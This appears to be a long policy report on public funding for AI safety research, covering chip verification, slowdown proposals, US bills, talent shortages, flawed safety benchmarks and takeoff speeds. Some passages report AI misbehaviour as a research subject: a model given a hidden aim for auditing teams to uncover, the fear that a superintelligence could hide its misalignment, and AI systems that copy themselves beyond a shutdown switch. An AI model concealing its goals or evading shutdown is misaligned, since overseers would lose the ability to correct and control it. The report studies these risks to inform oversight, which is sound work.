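All three proposals need ways to find out what other people's chips are doing. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of this problem. It describes four main approaches.

- Meters on a data centre record things like its power use, which can indicate whether the chips are training a model or running one.
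- Secure parts inside the chips confirm certain facts about the work without revealing the rest.
- Inspectors rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and check that the results match its records.
- A trusted AI system examines the secret material, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

The third approach can detect a large violation by checking only a small share of jobs. Suppose a forbidden training run appears in a data centre's records as 1,000 falsely described jobs, and inspectors rerun 1 percent of all jobs at random. The chance that they miss every forbidden job is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the owner can fit the run into 100 jobs, the chance rises to 37 percent. If the run takes place on chips that the inspectors don't know about, they will miss it however many jobs they check.

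IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and donors to turn these ideas into working equipment. Few university laboratories can afford to experiment, because a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack costs over $3 million. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would share such clusters and later build a data centre that outsiders could verify.

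It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use their chips. A team could win prizes by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. This is a good use of a small budget, because a government won't trust a device that nobody skilled has tried to defeat. IFP also wants DARPA to build prototypes, as its predecessor did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to detect secret nuclear tests.

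| Proposal | What a country must know about its rivals | Main unsolved research | What public money could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | They have no hidden data centres and do no banned research | Finding secret chips and small experiments | Chip tracking, inspection tools, rewards for informants |
| IFP's pacing | They move resources when they cross a threshold | Where to set thresholds, and how to check chip use without exposing secrets | More staff at US CAISI, test clusters, prizes, a verifiable data centre |
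| Deterrence | Whether a project is a bid for dominance | How to recognise such a project and signal what would provoke an attack | Intelligence analysis, ways to show rivals inside data centres |

Companies have little reason to pay for most of this research, but governments have other uses for it, so the money wouldn't be wasted if superintelligence turned out to be far off. For example, they could use the same tools to check whether smugglers had broken export controls.

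### How slowing down became a mainstream idea

For some years, AI companies' own promises were the closest thing to a limit on development. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version. According to Semafor, it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

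Both changes result from competition between the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this competition to a prisoner's dilemma. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did pause training temporarily, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

On 28 July, over 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives. The statement is largely a request for public money and diplomacy. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They don't ask for an immediate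 slowdown. They say that no company or country can realistically slow down alone, and that the means to do it together don't yet exist.

In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website in early September (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the companies to slow down together until alignment and safety had caught up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own case on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

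1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

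Amodei also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips and stolen models. That might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese officials that pacing is a way of keeping them behind. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, making this accusation.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support, but President Trump did not. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Romero also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

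Others distrusted Amodei as the source of the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes things worse, but objects to the industry regulating itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company might well benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down. That is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

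### The bills before Congress

The November elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced, but most of their sponsors are staying. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills.

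| Bill or plan | Main power over AI development | What officials would need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Recognise such a risk in time |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new agency exists | Detect large training runs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the government could order it | Confirm that the switch works on systems that copy themselves elsewhere |
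| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Bans models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Define and test for self-improvement |

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, seemed the most likely bill to pass because both parties supported it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting it to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and to leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

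In November, Amodei (2026) published his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards them as a minimum and opposes any law that broadly overrides the states. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks an override is unlikely at present for any bill strong enough to matter. He thinks Congress is more likely to fund US CAISI properly, by putting the money into one of the large spending bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign.

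### Does research need a slowdown to be useful?

Wiblin argues that measures like this won't be enough. He wants companies to slow down while their models are at about human level, so that people have time to test them, check their work and improve alignment methods. If companies don't slow down, he thinks it more likely than not that somebody will build a misaligned superintelligence that can hide its misalignment.

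If he is right, spending more on research while development continues at full speed may achieve little. Money can pay for more experiments at once, but it does less to speed up work that must happen in order because each result suggests the next question. The Alignment Project took seven months to announce its first grants. A one-year grant from that round ends in early 2027, by which time the companies will have replaced the models it began with. Delaying development by a year would give every project an extra year, including those nobody has thought to fund.

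However, some research is useful at any speed of development. OpenAI began using activation probes in its monitoring system within months of the Hugging Face attack. Research on verification also has to come before a slowdown, because rivals are unlikely to accept limits that they can't check. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to fund verification early and to expect only modest results from alignment grants without a slowdown.

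### The case that slowing does more harm than good

A slowdown could leave the same dangerous technology in the hands of whoever was least willing to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and IFP puts the gap at about eight months. Even a slowdown that everyone joined might lead to a sudden jump in progress if it limited training but let chips and new methods accumulate, because companies could put them all to use at once when it ended. MIRI's proposed ban on research is partly meant to prevent this, so less strict proposals are more open to the objection.

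A strict halt also requires governments to watch researchers and control a large part of the computer industry. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much bigger threat to freedom. That comparison is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because to others the surveillance does certain harm to prevent a speculative danger. Enforcing the halt by attacking another country's data centre could also start a war.

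Slowing development would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in 20, a year's delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so counting only deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,700. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 270.

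Somebody who puts the whole risk at 1 in 10,000 should therefore oppose the delay, while somebody who puts it at 10 percent should accept the delay if a year of work would remove even a twentieth of the risk. But this reasoning holds only if delay makes AI safer. People who think a slowdown would let a more reckless developer take the lead expect it to raise the risk, so they see no benefit to set against the lives lost to disease during the delay.

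## What stands between public money and useful research?

A government that accepts the case for this research still has to find people who can do it, choose good projects and keep paying for them. Critics doubt that governments can manage this, and some fear that successful research would make the danger worse.

### Too few researchers, and fewer judges

About 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018. By 2025 there were about six times as many, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Including people in policy and advocacy brings the total to roughly 1,100. The research firm Glass.ai searched public sources for a March 2026 Mint column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent. The first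 three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own figures.

More money doesn't necessarily produce more researchers. METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it can raise the money to grow but can't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report. Anthropic advertises alignment jobs at $350,000 to $500,000, according to 세계일보's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a South Korean article from October. At that rate, the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 would pay for one researcher for little more than a year. A government that tried to spend quickly might mostly bid up salaries, or move people from one safety team to another.

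The shortage is mainly of experienced people. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about which skills were missing. Training schemes expect to turn out over 2,000 people in 2026, but many will need a supervisor, and few researchers have the experience to supervise. Even fewer people choose which projects get money. By one estimate, 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide work on AI safety. The outside experts who could help them often work for AI companies or compete for the same grants.

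However, governments can draw on people who don't yet work in the field. The Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications, some from economists and physicists. About 8 percent of the papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 were on safety, and only about a sixth of those safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or its funders. Governments are also used to paying for doctorates and professorships, which is how most sciences get their senior researchers, but a doctorate takes about five years.

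AI agents could relieve the shortage sooner, since they already do some alignment research for a few dollars an hour. But if they produce a hundred times as many results, the shortage of people who can judge which ones to believe could get worse.

### Paying for the wrong score

An official who can't judge the research may rely on a number instead, such as a model's score on a safety test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such scores measure safety or just general ability. They combined the results of 26 chatbots on 12 ability tests, in subjects like mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100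 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
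| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as ability tests track each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests had this problem. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They add that researchers also have a reason to do this, because describing ordinary work as safety research can help win a grant. They don't estimate how often this happens.

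These results help a funder decide what not to pay for. If a problem shrinks as models improve, companies will probably fix it anyway. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons, so research on those problems is less likely to duplicate companies' commercial work. But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, since random scores would also have one. A method can also be useful even if scores on its test correlate highly with capability, because a researcher can apply it to one model and compare the scores before and after, which keeps the model's size out of the comparison. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers often ignore such rules once a test becomes popular.

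Later work has found further problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The score combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" identifies all of them and is correct 52.7 percent of the time. It scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A prize based on this score could therefore go to a program that does no reasoning.

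*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, covering 56 tests and 53 models. It found that safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently. How a test marks its answers predicted its results better than what it was meant to measure did. In one item from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests.

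Better tests are possible. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites one, MASK, on which honesty does not correlate with general capability. The paper's own study of 37 kinds of behaviour found that good behaviour in one area tends to go with good behaviour in others, which is more encouraging than the results from Desai and colleagues. Officials also need not choose projects by score. The Alignment Project relied on expert reviewers, and ARIA pays for mathematics that has no score to improve, but both approaches depend on the few people able to judge the work.

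### When safety research speeds up AI

Safetywashing wastes money, but research that really improves safety could do more harm if it also brings dangerous AI closer. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to do better on many safety tests, but this correlation doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable.

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The method helped make ChatGPT possible later that year, and ChatGPT's success brought money and competitors into the industry. Critics conclude that safety researchers sped up the race they were worried about.

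Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in 2023. He argued that companies would have found something similar before long, and that holding it back would have left people underestimating what their models could do until someone found out and caused a more sudden jump. He also saw it as a necessary step towards methods such as debate. Some of this is hard to dispute, because nobody can supervise a model with complex feedback before learning to use simple feedback. But even if someone else would have developed the method soon, safety researchers could have lost most of a year if it arrived a year early.

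The two sides also disagree about what the method does, and Ren and colleagues set out both arguments. Defenders say it makes a model easier to direct and adds little to the model's knowledge. Sceptics reply that people prefer competent answers, so training a model to give answers people like is largely training it to be competent. Both arguments can be true. Before this training, a model may be able to answer a question but continue the text with more questions instead. Getting it to answer adds no knowledge, but it turns an awkward research tool into a product that millions of people will pay for.

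A funder should compare how much a project advances safety with how much it speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose a project does as much for safety as six months of ordinary work. If it also brings superintelligence forward by two months, safety researchers are four months better off, but if it brings it forward by eight, they are two months worse off. Nobody can measure either number well, but a rough guess is enough to separate many projects. Tools for checking a rival's data centre do little to improve anyone's model, while a better way to train agents on long tasks might improve models a great deal.

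Government grants are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI, so most of them can't make much difference to how fast it develops. But a small budget could still have a large effect, since it took only a handful of researchers to develop training from human feedback.

### Access to models and computing power

Some useful research needs very little equipment. The study by Desai and colleagues took about 1,050 hours on an advanced chip, which would cost a few thousand dollars to rent. Wang and colleagues, all independent researchers, sent questions to commercial models over the internet. Anyone can buy this access, but a company may change or withdraw a model before someone else can repeat the work.

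Asking a model questions is often not enough to find its hidden faults. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden aim and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask it questions, failed. One experiment with four teams can't show how often questioning alone would fail.

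Outsiders can examine models whose makers publish them in full, but the most advanced models are usually secret. Mint cites a Stanford study from late 2025 that suggests AI companies have become more opaque. Training experiments on a large model also cost far more than an ordinary grant provides. Governments are short of computing power too. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has complained of a gap in the US government's supercomputing for AI.

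Researchers' need for access is a reason for governments to offer more than money. A charity can only ask a company for access, but a government can make access a condition of a contract or require it by law. It can also give researchers clearance to see secret information, as it does in weapons research. If governments don't use these powers, a company can refuse access to researchers whose findings it dislikes, and researchers may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access.

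### Money with strings attached

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warned that public money might come "with strings attached", because officials could try to use advances in AI for military or economic dominance, or against political opponents at home. He proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money under jointly agreed rules that forbid using the results to dominate anyone. If one country's democracy failed, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the other laboratories would have comparable AI to counter the threat.

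Bengio's plan would make it harder for any one government to misuse the research, but it would do much less to prevent the research from speeding up AI. He wanted the laboratories to build defensive AI more intelligent than any rogue system, so they would have to compete at the leading edge. He would have kept their methods secret, but the methods could still leak. His later work at LawZero, on a system without goals of its own, looks like a safer use for such laboratories.

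Congress can also cut public funding. In April 2026 the White House asked it to cut NSF's budget by 55 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. House appropriators proposed $7 billion instead, and the Senate's bill included about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November article by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The two chambers had not agreed on a figure.

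The White House wanted NSF to concentrate its remaining money on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission, so AI research might have escaped the worst of the cuts. But the plan would also have closed the directorate that funds the social, behavioural and economic sciences. Work like the mechanism design research funded by the Alignment Project comes from economics, so NSF could easily lose the people who do it even while putting AI first.

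Uncertainty about funding does damage even if Congress rejects a proposed cut, because a university can't promise a student five years of support from a budget that might halve. A University of North Carolina researcher interviewed in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) said that their computer science department has limited recruitment to three graduate researchers since 2024 for lack of money. That limit began before the cut was proposed, so it is an example of what a funding shortage does, not an effect of the proposal.

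Private funding is no more secure, as OpenAI showed when it disbanded its Superalignment team. The best protection is to have several funders and to pay multi-year grants up front. Researchers in Toronto could then continue their work if the US government lost interest.

### Spending on present harms instead

Some critics would rather spend the money on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring or damage to people's mental health. One advantage of their case is that the victims already exist, and a researcher can often check whether a remedy helped them, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

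In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio rejects the choice between present harms and existential risk, and argues for rules that address all the harms together, with human rights at their centre. That is reasonable for laws, since one law can require tests for both bias and deception. It is less convincing for research budgets, because a panel that spends £1 million on debate research can't spend the same money on studying biased hiring software. Someone who thinks the existential risk is tiny would consider the hiring research a better use of the money.

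At present, though, the two kinds of research rarely compete for the same money. Canada's programme, for example, funds both. Both would also benefit from better tests. If the bias benchmark BBQ partly measures reasoning, people who worry about discrimination have been relying on a flawed test, and the researchers who know how to build a better one could also improve tests for deception.

### Three precedents

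Governments have bought protection against rare disasters before, and have paid for research on the dangers of a technology while developing it.

| Programme | Public money | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey | About $4 million a year for much of its first decade | Finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide | Reached by 2011, about three years late |
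| Operation Warp Speed | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | Vaccines that worked in trials, and 300 million doses by January 2021 | First vaccine in seven months; about 64 million doses by the end of January |
| Ethics research in the Human Genome Project | 3%, later 5%, of the US health institutes' genome budget, or very roughly $100 million in all | Never precisely defined | A new field of research, and support for a 2008 law against genetic discrimination |

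NASA's survey was cheap because everyone agreed on the task. Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a new telescope spots 100 large asteroids and 93 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 93 percent complete. But even with a clear target, NASA needed enough money. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020 but did not fund the telescope it needed, and by the deadline NASA had found well under half.

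Operation Warp Speed dealt with uncertainty by backing six vaccines at once and paying for factories before anyone knew which would work. Some of the six never reached American patients, but backing them was still worthwhile. The approach depended, however, on decades of earlier research and on a decisive test. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with eight who had received the vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government had agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if the vaccine worked.

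There is no equivalent of a vaccine trial for superintelligence, and researchers disagree about what a safety score should mean. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 only because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. Backing several approaches at once still makes sense, perhaps more than it did for vaccines, but a government couldn't tell which one had succeeded by counting how many people got sick. It also couldn't place an advance order for an alignment method, because it couldn't specify what it was ordering.

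NASA's method of counting what it has missed may be more useful. Researchers can plant faults in models, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden aim, and measure what share of them other teams find. A team that finds 19 out of 20 has shown more than one that finds ten. Natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones, and a superintelligence might hide its faults better than any model available for practice. Even so, the share found gives officials a measure that general ability alone can't easily inflate.

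The Human Genome Project is the closest precedent for funding research whose success nobody can measure. James Watson, the project's first director, set money aside for ethics from the start, which gave scholars steady funding for work that would otherwise have struggled to get it. But they had no authority over the project, and according to a 1992 congressional report, nobody had the job of turning their findings into policy. Safety research could easily have the same problem if governments fund it and companies are free to ignore it.

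### Choosing how to pay

Each way of paying solves some of these problems and leaves others.

| Form of funding | Problem it helps with most | Problem it leaves or worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Brings in people from other fields | Needs expert judges; a short grant gives little security |
| Prizes | Pays for results, so officials needn't judge applicants | Needs a measure that nobody can cheat |
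| A national laboratory | Senior staff, secret models and large computers in one place | Depends heavily on one government |
| Computing access | Lets outsiders run larger experiments | Helps capability research as much, and trains nobody |
| A required safety share | Safety money grows with the AI budget | Rewards relabelling |

Prizes work best for narrow tasks, such as finding a planted fault or fooling a device that inspects data centres, and poorly for theory, where the important step may be working out what question to ask. A national laboratory would suit long projects on models that companies won't publish, and it could train the supervisors the field lacks. But it would have to pay far more than governments usually do, or offer researchers something companies can't, such as the freedom to publish bad news. Computing access is more likely to help safety if it comes with access to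 a company's models and goes only to projects reviewers have approved.

The boldest proposal is to require that a fixed share of AI research funding go to safety. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and two dozen co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For NSF, a third of its AI spending would be over $230 million a year, more than six times the total funding of the Alignment Project. But "safety and ethical use" could include nearly any work on reliability, so an agency could probably reach a third by renaming what it already funds. To prevent this, the rule would need a narrower definition and reviewers from outside the agency.

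A third may also be more than the field could absorb. A third of the staff at the four companies that Glass.ai examined would be about 3,700 people, six times the 2025 estimate of the field's full-time researchers worldwide. The companies could spend much of the money on computing power instead, but they would still need people to decide how to use it. Starting with a smaller share and raising it in steps, as the US health institutes did when they went from 3 to 5 percent, would give universities time to train more researchers.

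## How fast could a takeoff be, and how much research would it leave time for?

Research on the risk from superintelligence is most useful if it is ready before superintelligence arrives, so its value depends partly on how long a takeoff lasts. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one would take decades or centuries, long enough to found institutions and train experts. A moderate one would take months or years, so people could respond, but mostly with the knowledge and organisations they already had. A fast one would take minutes, hours or days, so people would have to rely almost entirely on what they had prepared in advance.

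Later authors use "slow" and "fast" for different lengths of time than Bostrom did. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be far quicker than Bostrom's slow takeoff. In *AI 2027*, AI takes less than a year to go from outperforming the best human programmers to being superintelligent. Most people now call that fast, though Bostrom would have called it moderate.

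### How AI could speed up its own development

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the usual reason to expect a fast takeoff. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now means self-reinforcing growth in AI capability when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

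The fastest kind of takeoff involves only software, meaning the code, data and training methods behind a model. New chips take years to manufacture, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. It could also have a very large AI workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

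More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because they find the easy improvements first. Economists use *r* for the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that twice as many of them work twice as fast, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. After that doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 2, the second doubling requires about 1.41 times as much work as the first, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long, which is about 2.8 months. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling requires four times as much work and takes twice as long, or eight months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the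 one before.

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 2.8 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Third | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Fifth | 1 month | 4 months | 5.3 years |
| Tenth | 5 days | 4 months | 171 years |
| All ten together | 13 months | 3.3 years | 341 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. A fairly small difference in *r* determines whether that takes a year or several centuries.

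### What would break the pattern

With *r* at 2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. This is physically impossible, so the illustration must fail at some point. A chip can do only so much useful work, and *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far current software is from it.

A shortage of chips might stop the process much sooner. AI systems doing research would have to test their ideas, and the tests would use the same chips that the systems run on. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. The shortage matters less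 if small experiments can show what will work at large scale, but outsiders don't have the data to tell whether they can.

Experiments also take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the illustration the fifth doubling takes only one month. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor the generation time. He shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it can't fall below three months, there are at most four generations in a year, however good each one is.

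A fixed generation time would let people test each system before it builds the next, but the jump from one system to the next could still be very large. Ord warns that large jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose AI can improve a step that accounts for half the cost of training a model, but can't improve the rest. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only fall by half, which is one doubling of efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to be better at some parts of model training than others, and say this is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot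 that helps people pick apples, because agents have so far mostly found the improvements that were easiest to reach.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in them. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion, but for two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1.

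Chan and colleagues use the average of these results to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. If nothing else slowed it down, software progress would be ten times as fast as now after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

One of the averages in this calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because economists usually assume that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, since they duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the things that could slow progress. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate of progress, and *r* stayed at about 1.4, it would take about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. That would still be a very rapid acceleration, but it would give people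 another six months.

The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. The number of chips grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from the chips. In that case, *r* would be lower in the illustration, where researchers multiply while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. A cleverer AI researcher may also solve problems that any number of mediocre ones could not, so counting researchers could understate how effective the workforce would be.

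### What happened in 2026

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows a steep rise in how much the company's typical researcher spends on AI each day. Other company figures also rose steeply.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
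| Share of Anthropic's AI research that AI does with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
| How often Anthropic's models chose a better next step in research than human researchers did | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Daily AI spending by OpenAI's median researcher | Almost nothing, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 | Willison |

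The companies produced all these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research AI does. Most of the figures also measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they discover things. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI had made them about four times as productive, but technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. AI systems also still have obvious weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

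Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no more people or chips. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On their assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research about 15 percent more productive.

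They then compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the earlier model gave roughly no benefit, and accepted the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. If the real gain was only twofold, the figure falls to about 4 percent.

The 15 percent threshold assumes that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency once (an *r* of 1). At an *r* of 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, still above the estimate. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, it would be about 8 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself if the fourfold gain was real. The comparison is loose because the two groups count research effort differently, but it shows that this result can't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues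 call their calculation very rough, and they think each new point on the index adds more to research than earlier points did. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says that its authors can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

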